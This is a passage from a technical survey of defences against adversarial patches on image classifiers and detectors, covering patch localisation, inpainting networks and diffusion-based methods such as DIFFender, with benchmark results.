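| Pascal VOC detection, average precision | 120 by 120 pixels | 49.2% | 48.4% | 6.5% | 41.5% |

The detection row averages over several overlap requirements, most stricter than the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues used. At 0.5, average precision rose from 10.9% to 66.1%. The attack in that test was weaker than an unlimited patch because it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. For video, Xu and colleagues published results only for attackers who knew about PatchZero. On 202 clips of human actions, with patches covering 10% of the frame, accuracy under masked PGD was 82.67% with the defence and 3.96% without it.

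Training against adaptive attackers seems to have lowered PatchZero's accuracy against ordinary ones. In a separate ImageNet test by Xu and colleagues, networks trained only on non-adaptive patches reached 81.07% accuracy under masked PGD, almost as high as on clean images. The 75.60% in the table comes from a network that had also been through stage two.

The separate test also showed that networks generalize better from faint patches to bright ones than from bright to faint. Xu and colleagues trained one network on masked PGD and another on the masked Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes fainter patches and fools the undefended classifier less often. They then tested each network on the other attack. The network trained on Carlini-Wagner patches reached 80.71% against masked PGD, while the one trained on masked PGD reached only 71.67% against Carlini-Wagner patches.

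### Finding patches without training on them

The larger gap in detection is between patches that look like noise and patches that look like ordinary pictures. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested SAC on several kinds of patch and counted a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it. SAC found every noise-like patch. It found 34% to 38% of the printable patches, which attackers optimise to survive printing, and under 2% of the patches in five of the six natural-looking designs. SAC did well in Liu and colleagues' earlier tests on two attack methods it had not trained on, but at least one of those methods also makes noise-like patches.

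Jing and colleagues designed PAD (patch-agnostic defence) to work without examples of patches. It assumes that an attacker makes the patch separately from the scene, and that this leaves two traces. The patch should have little to do with the content around it, and it should differ from its surroundings in image quality. PAD computes a heat map for each trace.

The heat map for content uses mutual information, which measures how much window B reveals about window A:

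I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the entropy of A, and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains once B is known. The mutual information is 1 bit if the pixels in A are black or white with equal probability and those in B always match them, and 0 if the two windows are unrelated. PAD slides a window over the image and averages its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right of it.

Jing and colleagues argue that a patch should have low mutual information with its neighbours. But their published formulas use the average mutual information itself as the heat value, and a later step discards the lowest values, which by their argument should include the patch. The paper may leave out a step that inverts the map. Alternatively, the map may mainly pick out busy texture, because estimates of mutual information from small windows run high when the content is noisy. For example, if two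 unrelated windows each contain 16 pixels with 16 different values, pairing the pixels by position gives an estimate of 4 bits, the highest possible for windows of that size.

The heat map for quality relies on how JPEG compression rounds values. JPEG stores an image as frequency components, divides each by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 10, the value 37 becomes 40. Saving the image again with the same step leaves that 40 unchanged but changes a 37 in a newly added patch by 3. PAD saves the attacked image again at different quality settings and measures how much each area changes. A patch with a different compression history from the background will stand out at some settings.

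PAD then rescales the two maps to the same range, averages them with equal weight and keeps the top 20% of values in each image. Erosion removes stray dots, and dilation fills small holes. Since the threshold always keeps 20% of the pixels, it also marks suspect areas in clean images, but Jing and colleagues say that these are usually scattered, so erosion removes them. The remaining areas have ragged edges, so PAD uses Segment Anything, a general network that outlines every region in a picture and was not trained on patches. PAD blacks out each outlined region if more than half of it overlaps the remaining areas.

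The table gives mAP for Faster R-CNN on photographs of people from INRIA. The last two columns are averages over three printable and six natural-looking patches.

| Defence | Clean | Noise patch, 100 by 100 pixels | Printable patches | Natural-looking patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 3.8% | 55.9% | 65.2% |
| LGS | 96.0% | 96.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Jedi | 96.0% | 94.2% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
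| SAC | 96.1% | 96.2% | 82.7% | 66.4% |
| PAD | 96.1% | 96.3% | 87.1% | 83.5% |

All four defences did well against the noise patch because it sat in the top-left corner of each photograph, where blanking it out did little harm. The printable and natural-looking patches covered the people in the photographs. SAC came close to PAD on the printable patches but barely helped on the natural-looking ones. On APRICOT, PAD reduced the attack success rate to 2.27% without being trained on any patches. SAC reduced it to 2.17%, a difference of less than one photograph.

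When Jing and colleagues ran PAD with one heat map at a time, the quality map did better on four of five digital patches. They expect the reverse for printed patches, because a single camera captures both the patch and the scene, so their quality differs less.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, used a simpler method called NutNet, an autoencoder with only about 5,000 parameters. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. NutNet cuts a picture of 416 by 416 pixels into blocks of 13 by 13 and rebuilds each one separately. It treats a block as part of a patch if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

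An autoencoder trained only on clean pictures tends to learn to copy whatever it receives, including patches. Lin and colleagues prevent this by pasting random noise into some of the training images and training NutNet to turn those images into meaningless output. NutNet then reproduces ordinary blocks almost unchanged but badly distorts unfamiliar ones. Within each suspect block, it masks only the pixels with a large reconstruction error, so the mask can follow the outline of a patch of any shape. It fills the masked pixels with grey.

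Across six detectors, NutNet raised average precision from 49.3% to 72.6% for patches that hide people or objects, and lowered it by 0.4% on clean images. Other patches make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign. A lower score is better for these, and NutNet reduced it from 80.1% to 2.0%. SAC had almost no effect on this second kind of patch.

Lin and colleagues also report that NutNet's masks covered 97% of the true patch area on average, compared with 53% for SAC and 39% for Jedi. This measure doesn't count background that a mask covers by mistake, so it favours defences that blank out too much.

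### What work since 2025 has changed

Each of these papers used its own attacks and settings, so their scores are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences of this general kind on the same images, using 94 patches and eleven detectors. The patches were meant to hide people from the detectors, and the score is the average precision for detecting people.

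| Defence | Average precision for people, mean over eleven detectors |
|---|---|
| None | 30.7% |
| Jedi | 58.9% |
| SAC | 60.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% |
| PAD | 76.1% |
| NutNet | 76.5% |

LGS, a 2018 method that needs no training, beat SAC by more than ten points. *NAPGuard* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a patch detector specifically to recognise natural-looking patches. It produced the most accurate masks in the benchmark, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate even though its masks were only average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a defence by how well the protected detector works afterwards, not by how well the mask fits the patch.

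They also found that SAC's low score had more to do with its training data than with its design, which weakens the case against trained masks. They retrained SAC on their own, more varied collection and tested it on two kinds of patch left out of the training. Average precision with SAC rose from 4.2% to 71.3% for AdvCloak patches and from 34.3% to 64.5% for AdvTshirt patches. It also rose, but by less, for patches included in the training.

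Training on more data has not solved every problem. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained both SAC and PatchZero on patches from CARLA, a driving simulator. Both removed the noisy patches perfectly but missed one that resembled a mosaic of colours from the surroundings. SAC's shape completion also covered too much of the image, which made the vehicles harder to detect. This is the risk of a high tolerance in the 4 by 4 example.

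PAD has also had trouble outside digital tests. Jing and colleagues found it better than SAC and Jedi on 1,100 photographs of printed patches. But when Zheng and colleagues photographed thirty patches at different distances, angles and light levels, many other defences overtook PAD on the 540 images. PAD removed the patches but often blacked out the people too. This may be because a person against a plain background, like a patch, differs from the surroundings and forms a neat region for Segment Anything to outline. PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image.

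Several newer defences don't use patch examples. *AntiStyler* (2026) masks pixels whose style looks random, then cleans up the mask with a series of filters. It needs no training, raises mAP under attack by 8 to 15 points and processes 10 to 12 images per second. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) looks for patches with statistical outlier tests. *OD-SHIELD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a convolutional autoencoder to detect and remove unusual regions, an idea similar to NutNet's.

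Other defences alter the network's internal signals instead of the image. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) suppresses the signals that most influence the classifier's answer, without locating the patch. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, it had higher clean and robust accuracy than PatchCleanser, a defence that covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the predictions. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) applies a related method to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It changes the model's internal representations while the robot is running.

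*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) still describes locating a patch and masking or inpainting it as a prevailing approach. It adds that, as far as its authors know, researchers had tested existing defences against physical attacks only on patches, not on adversarial textures that cover a whole surface, such as a piece of clothing.

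## How do defences rebuild the covered area with trained inpainting networks?

SAC, PatchZero and PAD replace the patch with a plain fill. Other defences use a trained network to reconstruct the area, so that the vision model may recognise what the patch covered.

### Training a network to fill holes

Training an inpainting network takes a large pile of photographs and no labels. The program hides part of a photograph, the network fills the hole, and the program compares the result with the original. Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Context Encoders*, used this method to fill holes too large for classical inpainting. With M as the mask for the hole and F as the network, the reconstruction loss is

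L_rec = ‖M·(x − F((1 − M)·x))‖₂

The double bars combine the squared errors of the hidden pixels into one number. Training with this loss alone produces blurry fills. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), guessing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 always gives 0.25. Training therefore favours grey over either of the possible true values.

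Pathak and colleagues reduced the blur by adding a critic, a second network D that estimates the probability that an image is an untouched original. The critic's training increases

log D(x) + log(1 − D(F((1 − M)·x)))

and the inpainter's training decreases it. The critic can easily recognise a grey smear as a repair, so the inpainter does better by settling on one sharp, plausible answer. A pair of networks trained against each other in this way is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The inpainter's full loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction and critic terms.

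Unlike classical methods, a trained network also uses patterns it has learned from many other images, such as how windows are arranged on a façade or where a dog's head joins its body. The network from *Context Encoders* has a layer that links every position in the image, so distant content can influence the fill. It did better than Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill when the hole cut through an object and slightly worse when the hole contained only texture.

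A plausible fill can still be wrong. *Structural inpainting* (2018) points out that people usually inpaint a photograph to remove something, which is the opposite of faithful reconstruction. If a patch completely covers a bird on a branch, the network may paint a convincing empty branch, leaving no bird for the classifier to recognise.

### Februus and backdoor triggers

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses a GAN to defend against backdoor attacks. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model works normally until it receives an image with a chosen trigger, such as a flower sticker on a stop sign. Februus finds the trigger with GradCAM, a coarse saliency map computed from the last convolutional layer. It covers every area where the map exceeds a set threshold with a neutral colour, and the GAN then repaints those areas. The GAN has two critics,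 one for the whole image and one for the repaired region, and is trained on images with holes of random size and position.

On four datasets of everyday objects, traffic signs and faces, Februus cut the attack success rate from 100% to at most 0.25%. Accuracy on the repaired images was at most 0.3 points below that of a model without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly above it. When the trigger covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because the GAN had too much to rebuild.

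Februus performed much worse against adversarial patches. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) tested it on face images with patches and measured a robust accuracy of 0.2%. They attribute this to its fixed threshold, which misses any patch with too little influence on the prediction.

### Jujutsu: testing the suspected patch on other images

Jujutsu, their own defence, has no such threshold. It finds the most suspicious region of every image and tests whether that region acts like a patch. The test assumes that the patch is universal, meaning it works on any image, as AdvP does. A "toaster" patch should still produce "toaster" when pasted into another photograph, whereas a piece of a real object usually won't produce that object's label.

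Jujutsu finds the region by averaging the saliency maps of several noisy copies of the image. It then replaces each value in the averaged map with the mean of the surrounding 51 by 51 pixels, so that a single stray pixel doesn't determine the box's position. It centres a box 102 pixels wide on the highest value, which covers about 20% of the image. A patch covering 7% is about 59 pixels wide, so the box also covers a large area of the original image around it.

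Jujutsu pastes the contents of the box into two clean images from a private collection, placing them where they least influence each image's label to avoid covering the main object. If the classifier gives both altered images the same label as the suspect image, Jujutsu raises an alarm. It then deletes some or all of the pixels in the box from the suspect image and fills the gaps with PICNet, an existing inpainting GAN.

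Finally, the classifier labels the repaired image. If the label has changed, Jujutsu accepts the new one; otherwise, it treats the alarm as false and keeps the original label. This check helps when, for example, a small dog fits entirely inside the box. The pasted dog can make both test images look like dogs, but a good repair of the original should still show a dog.

Chen and colleagues tested Jujutsu on universal patches designed to produce a chosen label. The patches were placed at random positions and covered 5% to 7% of the image. The table gives averages over the three patch sizes, with every pixel in the box deleted. The attackers did not take the defence into account.

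| Images | Attacks detected | False alarms before the final check | False alarms after it | Attacked images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 77.5% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 99.7% | 8.8% | 0.9% | 95.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 87.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Place365 (scenes) | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 81.4% |

The Place365 classifier is only 54.5% accurate on clean images. Accuracy under attack can exceed this because Chen and colleagues, like Kang and colleagues, counted only images that the classifier labelled correctly without the patch, so the baseline for the last column is 100%.

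On ImageNet, the defence broke the attack in 96.9% of cases but restored the right label in only 77.5%. In about 19% of cases, then, the repair removed the attacker's label but left the image with another wrong one. This gap was widest for faces, at 23 points, because PICNet has to paint a particular person's features.

Deleting more of the image makes the repair harder. When Chen and colleagues widened the box from 78 to 122 pixels on ImageNet, detection rose from 91.9% to 99.1%, but robust accuracy fell from 81.9% to 63.1%. They saw a similar effect with a printed patch filmed next to a phone. With a box 142 pixels wide, robust accuracy was 95.3% when they deleted half of the pixels in the box and 81.9% when they deleted all of them.

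*Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) lists Jujutsu's robust accuracy as only 60%. But its figure for LGS, 53.86%, exactly matches the one Chen and colleagues had published, so its comparison may reuse older results.

Jujutsu's assumptions about the attack are a more serious problem. An untargeted patch can produce different labels on different images, so the pasting test doesn't work. When Chen and colleagues skipped that test and repaired every image, robust accuracy was 55.2% and the false-alarm rate was 44%.

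In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested Jujutsu on ImageNet with several kinds of targeted patch. AdvP and LaVAN patches produced the attacker's label at most 0.3% of the time. GDPA succeeded 94.0% of the time, masked PGD 95.1%, and IAP, their own nearly invisible patch, 99.8%. All the patches were 84 pixels wide, so size can't explain the difference. One likely cause is the saliency map, since in about 70% of IAP images the area with the most influence did not overlap the patch. Another is the pasting test, because a patch made for one image may not work on others.

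### RLID: training the localiser and the inpainter in turn

Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, trained both halves of their Region Localizing and Inpainting Defense (RLID) on attacked images. An encoder turns the image into features, and two branches use those features to find the patch. One branch detects the patch's outline, where its appearance clashes with the surroundings, and the other detects its adversarial effect, which shows up as unusually large values in the deeper features.

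Patches usually cover less than 3% of the image, so a network that always predicted an empty mask would be right about 97% of the pixels. RLID's localisation loss discourages this by treating the two kinds of error separately:

L_hole = relu(P − T) + α·relu(T − P)

P is the predicted map, T is the true one, and relu sets negative values to zero. The first term penalises marking a clean pixel, and the second penalises missing a patch pixel. Raising α increases the penalty for missed patch pixels.

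A third branch repaints the patch. It first adjusts the mean and spread of the features in the hole to match those of a ring just around it. In a test with AdvP patches, using the whole image instead of the ring lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 87.4%, probably because the background around a traffic sign looks very different from the sign. Removing the adversarial-effect branch in the same test lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, so the outline was enough to find most patches.

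The inpainter's loss combines pixel error, a GAN critic and a feature loss:

L_fm = Σ β_i·|V_i(x) − V_i(x̂)|

Here x̂ is the repaired image, V_i is the output of layer i in VGG19, a pretrained image classifier, and β_i is the weight given to that layer. Chen and Wei gave deeper layers more weight because a patch's effect grows as it passes through a network.

Training the localiser and inpainter together through a shared encoder from the start worked poorly, because the localiser pushes the features towards yes-or-no values while the inpainter needs detail. Chen and Wei first trained the localiser with a temporary encoder and used its masks to train the main encoder and the inpainter. They then froze the main encoder and adjusted the localiser to it. Finally, they froze the localiser too and finished training the inpainter.

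The reported average "recovering success rate" of 57% for RLID is a gain in percentage points. Average accuracy rose from 29.7% without a defence to 87.1% with RLID, across three classifiers (ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and VGG19) and three attacks (AdvP, LaVAN and the real stickers from *Adversarial Sticker*), with patches covering 5% of the image. The classifiers averaged 95.0% on clean images, so RLID recovered about 88% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The best competing defence gained 37 points.

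All of these images showed German traffic signs, and the test set had only 800. Signs follow strict designs, so a missing piece is easier to reconstruct than in an ordinary photograph. RLID had also trained on examples of the attacks, unlike LGS and Digital Watermarking. It still worked against a new attack if the patches had a familiar shape, but did much worse with unfamiliar shapes or softer edges. In a test on a sign detector with only 50 images, it raised the average mAP under attack from 0.22 to 0.47, compared with 0.89 on clean images.

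### Natural-looking pixels or matching features

PICNet, the inpainter in Jujutsu, learns to produce natural-looking images without using the protected classifier in training, so Jujutsu can easily be used with other classifiers. Its robust accuracy on six more ImageNet classifiers ranged from 69.0% to 82.2%. Adapting it to a different type of image is harder. To protect a recogniser for VGGFace2, another collection of faces, Chen and colleagues had to train PICNet from scratch, and after a week of training on part of the collection, Jujutsu reached only 37.3%.

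Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, also located patches without using the classifier. Their defence masks blocks with unusually large differences between neighbouring pixels and fills them using a simple GAN. Across six ImageNet classifiers, it raised average accuracy under attack from 42.4% to 60.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.9% to 66.7%.

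Pixel error doesn't measure how much a mistake changes an image's meaning. A few wrong pixels on a speed-limit sign can turn a 3 into an 8, while a much larger error in the sky may not matter. A feature loss can give more weight to details that affect recognition, so RLID uses one. DIFFender, a defence built on a diffusion model, also uses a feature loss.

RLID uses the same VGG19 to compute its feature loss whichever classifier it protects. The results show no sign that this favours classifiers similar to VGG19. RLID's average accuracy was 85.2% when protecting a VGG19, compared with 86.3% for Inception-V3 and 89.9% for ResNet-50, though the comparison is rough because the classifiers faced different patches.

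Training the inpainting network to match the protected model's own features would focus the repair on the details that model uses. Doan and colleagues suggested going further by training Februus's GAN to raise the classifier's accuracy on repaired images. This would require labelled images, which the GAN's existing training does not need.

Either approach ties the inpainter to one version of the model. An updated model may rely on details the inpainter never learned to restore, so engineers would have to test the pair again and perhaps retrain the inpainter. They would also need access to the model's internal values, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide. A car with separate networks for signs and pedestrians might need two inpainters, and would then have to repair each camera image twice.

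Engineers can also train the inpainter without the vision model and use that model only to check the repairs. *REVIVE* (2026), a system for repairing vandalised images in autonomous vehicles, checks how closely a repair resembles the original and whether the detector YOLOv8 gives consistent results on it. Some newer defences don't train an inpainter. *DisPatch* (2025), for example, uses an off-the-shelf diffusion model.

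## How does DIFFender use one diffusion model to find and repaint a patch?

DIFFender uses an existing diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, both to find the patch and to paint over it. Kang and colleagues presented DIFFender at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) described it in more detail and extended it to infrared cameras. They had first tried DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier that works against faint noise, and found that it fails on patches.

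### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model learns from photographs that a program has deliberately spoiled with random noise. In the version by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the program adds a little noise in each of 1,000 steps. It doesn't have to run the steps one by one, because a formula gives the image after t steps directly:

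x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image and ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ᾱ_t sets the balance between them. It is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t, where β is the amount of noise added at each step and rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. At t = 500, ᾱ_t is about 0.079, so the formula becomes x_500 = 0.28·x_0 + 0.96·ε.

The model itself is a noise predictor, a U-Net that takes the noisy image and the step number and estimates ε. Training needs no labels. The program picks a photograph, a step and some noise at random, and adjusts the predictor ε_θ to reduce

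‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Once the predictor has estimated the noise, rearranging the first formula gives an estimate of the clean image in one step:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 and receives noise of −0.5 at t = 500. The noisy value is 0.28·0.6 − 0.96·0.5 = −0.312. If the predictor returns exactly −0.5, the formula gives back 0.6. If it returns −0.4, the formula gives about 0.26, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 0.34 in the pixel. At t = 150, the same error in the noise would shift the pixel by only 0.05.

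One-step estimates are blurry for the same reason as fills trained on reconstruction loss alone: squared error favours the average of all the plausible answers. To get a sharp picture, the model moves back one step at a time:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t·z

Each step removes a small part of the predicted noise and, except in the last step, adds fresh noise z of strength σ_t. This added noise pushes the result towards one definite image instead of an average. If the process starts from pure noise, the model generates a whole picture, and Ho and colleagues observed that the large shapes appear first and the details last. If it starts from a partly noised photograph, the model keeps whatever the noise has not hidden and generates the rest.

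### DiffPure restores the whole image

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) turned this process into a purifier called DiffPure. It adds noise to the attacked image up to a chosen noise ratio t*, then uses the model to reverse the noising and produce a clean image, which goes to the classifier. A ratio of 0.15 corresponds to 150 of the 1,000 steps. The added noise should hide the attacker's changes but leave enough of the picture for the model to restore.

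Nie and colleagues proved two results that pull in opposite directions. As the ratio rises, noised attacked images become statistically more like noised clean ones, which favours a high ratio. But the distance between the restored image x̂ and the clean image x has an upper limit that also rises. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C₁ + γ·C₂

where ε_a is the attacker's change to the image. C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, C₂ depends on how large the model's outputs can get, and γ grows with t* from a starting value of zero. With no noise at all, the last two terms vanish and the attacker's change remains in full.

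This limit is too loose to be useful for choosing a ratio. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels at a ratio of 0.15, the middle term alone is at least 280 under the noise schedule described above. By comparison, faint noise that changes every value by 4/255 of the full range has a length of about 12.

Researchers therefore have to find the best ratio by experiment. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, clean accuracy fell steadily as the ratio rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a ratio between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the attack. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used 0.15 against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. A ResNet-50 with DiffPure had 40.9% robust accuracy, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they compared it with.

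A defense can add more noise to an image without losing much accuracy if the classifier's task is simple. Nie and colleagues also protected a classifier that decides whether a person in a portrait is wearing glasses. At a ratio of 0.5, it still classified 93.8% of clean portraits correctly. A model trained on faces can repaint much of a portrait without adding or removing glasses, but an ImageNet classifier has to choose among a thousand labels, some of which differ only in detail.

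### Why the patch survives

Wei and colleagues tried DiffPure at four ratios on an image with a patch. The two middle columns of the table show the weights the noising formula gives the image and the noise under Ho and colleagues' schedule. Other diffusion models use other schedules, so the same ratio can mean a different amount of noise.

| Noise ratio | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise | Restored image |
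|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | Patch still there |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | Patch still there |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 1.00 | Scene badly altered |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.00 | Scene badly altered |

At a ratio of 0.15, noising shrinks faint noise of 4/255 to about 0.028 on the scale from −1 to 1 and adds random noise sixteen times as strong. A patch pixel that has gone from black to white has changed by 2 on that scale, and after noising the change is still about 1.8, nearly four times the strength of the random noise.

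At 0.5, the change to that pixel shrinks to 0.56, which is weaker than the noise. But a patch covers thousands of neighbouring pixels, and random noise largely averages out over such an area, so the patch's larger shapes still show through. So do those of the objects in the scene, and because a patch has at least as much contrast as they do, no ratio hides the patch and leaves everything else visible. Fu and colleagues credit DIFFender with identifying this limitation.

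The accuracy figures are broadly consistent with this account. When Wei and colleagues used DiffPure to purify images before Inception-V3 classified them, accuracy was 10.5% under AdvP and 15.2% under LaVAN. Both attacks were adapted to DiffPure. Under GDPA, which was not adapted to DiffPure, accuracy was 67.6%, only slightly higher than the 64.8% without any defence. However, DiffPure also reduced accuracy from 100% to 65.2% on the same kind of images without a patch. Damage to the scene could therefore account for most of the errors under GDPA, whether or not the patch survived.

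### Restorations that disagree about the patch

While testing DiffPure, Wei and colleagues noticed that the patch and the scene behave differently near a ratio of 0.5. If the model restores the same attacked image several times with different noise, the scene comes out much the same each time, and the versions differ mostly inside the patch. Something strange remains where the patch was, but its pixels change from one version to the next. The researchers call this effect Adversarial Anomaly Perception.

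The one-step formula suggests why an intermediate ratio would suit this comparison. It multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t, which is about 0.5 at a ratio of 0.15, 3.4 at 0.5 and 60 at 0.9. At a low ratio, every estimate is close to a copy of the input, so the estimates differ little anywhere. At a very high ratio, the model reconstructs the whole scene from very little information, so the estimates differ everywhere.

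According to Wei and colleagues, a diffusion model's restorations of the patched area vary because the model has trouble fitting the patch into what it has learned about natural photographs. An optimised pattern is far more complex than anything in those photographs, and an ordinary sticker may look natural by itself but be in an odd place.

This explanation is a conjecture. Kang and colleagues supported it with measurements on 100 ImageNet images, where the differences were concentrated in the patch. That shows the effect occurs but doesn't establish its cause. Gravel or dense leaves might also come out differently each time, because noise hides fine detail and the model has to generate it again. If so, the cue would be somewhat like Jedi's entropy test, although a diffusion model has been trained on many images of gravel and should at least restore it as gravel.

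### From two restorations to a mask

Stable Diffusion's noise predictor also takes a prompt, a short text that steers the result. The model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, in which each position represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

DiffEdit, an earlier image-editing method, used prompts to produce masks, so the user didn't have to outline anything. As *InstructEdit* (2023) describes it, DiffEdit predicts the noise once with a caption of the existing image and once with a caption of the desired one, then compares the predictions. If the captions are "a bowl of apples" and "a bowl of pears", the predictions should differ mainly where the fruit is.

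DIFFender compares a prompted restoration with an unprompted one. It adds noise to the attacked image up to a ratio of 0.5, then makes a one-step estimate x_a with a localisation prompt, such as the word "adversarial", and another, x_b, with an empty prompt. It does this three times. At each position in the latent, it adds up the absolute differences between x_a and x_b over all the channels, averages the three totals and normalises the result. The mask is

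M̂ = 1 where (1/3)·Σ|x_a − x_b| > θ, and 0 elsewhere

with θ as the threshold.

Averaging matters because the result of a single comparison depends heavily on the noise. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a position on a lawn has differences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. It would be masked based on the second comparison alone, but the average is 0.3, so it is left unmasked. A position inside the patch with differences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 averages 0.7, so it is masked even though one difference is below θ.

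The raw mask usually has small errors, so DIFFender smooths it with a Gaussian blur and then widens it by dilation. The finished mask extends slightly beyond the patch, which helps the repainted area match its surroundings and lowers the risk of leaving a strip of the patch behind.

One-step estimates are blurry, but this does little harm at this stage because DIFFender only needs to locate where they differ. Using them also avoids running the full sequence of steps for every comparison.

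DIFFender can cause errors on clean images. Some part of any picture will vary more than the rest, and if the normalisation stretches every map to the same range, that part will exceed the threshold even when there is no patch. With DIFFender switched on, Inception-V3 mislabelled 8.6% of the clean images it had previously labelled correctly.

### Repainting from noise, but only inside the mask

To repaint the patch, DIFFender follows Stable Diffusion's inpainting procedure. The noise predictor has five extra input channels, which carry the mask and the image with the masked area removed. The model starts from noise and runs all the denoising steps, guided by a restoration prompt such as "clean".

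The mask lets DIFFender avoid the conflict that made DiffPure fail. DiffPure has to apply one noise ratio to the whole image, whereas DIFFender can rebuild the masked area from scratch while the predictor still has the intact surroundings as input. But if the mask misses part of the patch, the inpainting model treats the leftover pixels as part of the scene and may extend them into the masked area.

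The full sequence is much slower than the one-step comparisons, so DIFFender can skip it when it finds no patch. Repainting improves accuracy over a plain fill, but by less than finding the patch does. Under AdvP, accuracy was 88.3% with repainting and 84.0% with the masked pixels set to zero.

A more recent defence, *Diffbias*, also uses one diffusion model to find and repaint the patch. It looks for anomalies in the image's path over several denoising steps, instead of comparing one-step estimates.

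### Tuning the prompts on eight images

Stable Diffusion converts each word of a prompt into a vector. The most useful vectors need not correspond to any real word, so Wei and colleagues find them by training. Each of the two prompts, one for localisation and one for restoration, consists of sixteen adjustable vectors. At 768 numbers per vector, training adjusts about 25,000 numbers in all, compared with roughly a million in SAC's U-Net. It does not change Stable Diffusion's weights.

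The program needs only eight attacked images, all from the same attack. In the main tests, this was AdvP. It adjusts the vectors to reduce the sum of three losses. The mask loss compares the estimated mask M̂ with the true mask M:

L_CE = −Σ M_i·log(M̂_i)

The pixel loss, |x_r − x|, compares the repaired image x_r with the clean original x. The feature loss, like RLID's, compares their features in a neural network:

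d = Σ_l 1/(H_l·W_l) · Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (y_r − y_c)‖²

At each position (h, w) in layer l, y_r and y_c are the rescaled features of the repaired and clean images. The symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication, w_l holds the weight of each channel, and H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width.

The mask loss as published penalises only missed patch pixels. Clean pixels marked by mistake drop out of the sum because M_i is zero for them, whereas SAC's training loss penalises them too. A mask over the entire picture would therefore minimise the mask loss. The pixel and feature losses discourage this, because repainting the entire picture would move it far from the original.

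Wei and colleagues compared tuned prompts with empty ones and with the words "adversarial" and "clean". The table gives accuracy for Inception-V3. The AdvP and LaVAN attacks were adapted to the defence.

| Prompts | No patch | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 89.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| Written by hand | 87.3% | 77.9% | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| Tuned | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 75.0% |

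The result for empty prompts is probably the best evidence for the original observation. Without text, the two restorations can differ only because of random noise, yet accuracy under AdvP rose from zero to 76.4%. Hand-written prompts added only 1.5 points. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures, and few captions are likely to use "adversarial" for a colourful square that fools a classifier.

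Tuning added 11.9 points over empty prompts under AdvP, the attack used in the eight examples, but only 5.1 under LaVAN and 3.9 under GDPA. So the tuned prompts also helped against other attacks, but part of their benefit was specific to AdvP. Swin-S had less room to improve, since it already reached 89.8% under AdvP with empty prompts. Tuning raised this to 94.5%.

Almost all of the improvement under AdvP came from better masks. Without the mask loss, Inception-V3's accuracy was 76.2%, about the same as with empty prompts. Leaving out either the pixel loss or the feature loss lowered it only to 87.1%, a difference of six of the 512 test images. The pixel loss made more difference on clean images, where accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.3% without it. Wei and colleagues argue that localisation and restoration strengthen each other when tuned together, but these figures give only modest support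 for that, at least on attacked images.

### Other classifiers, faces and real objects

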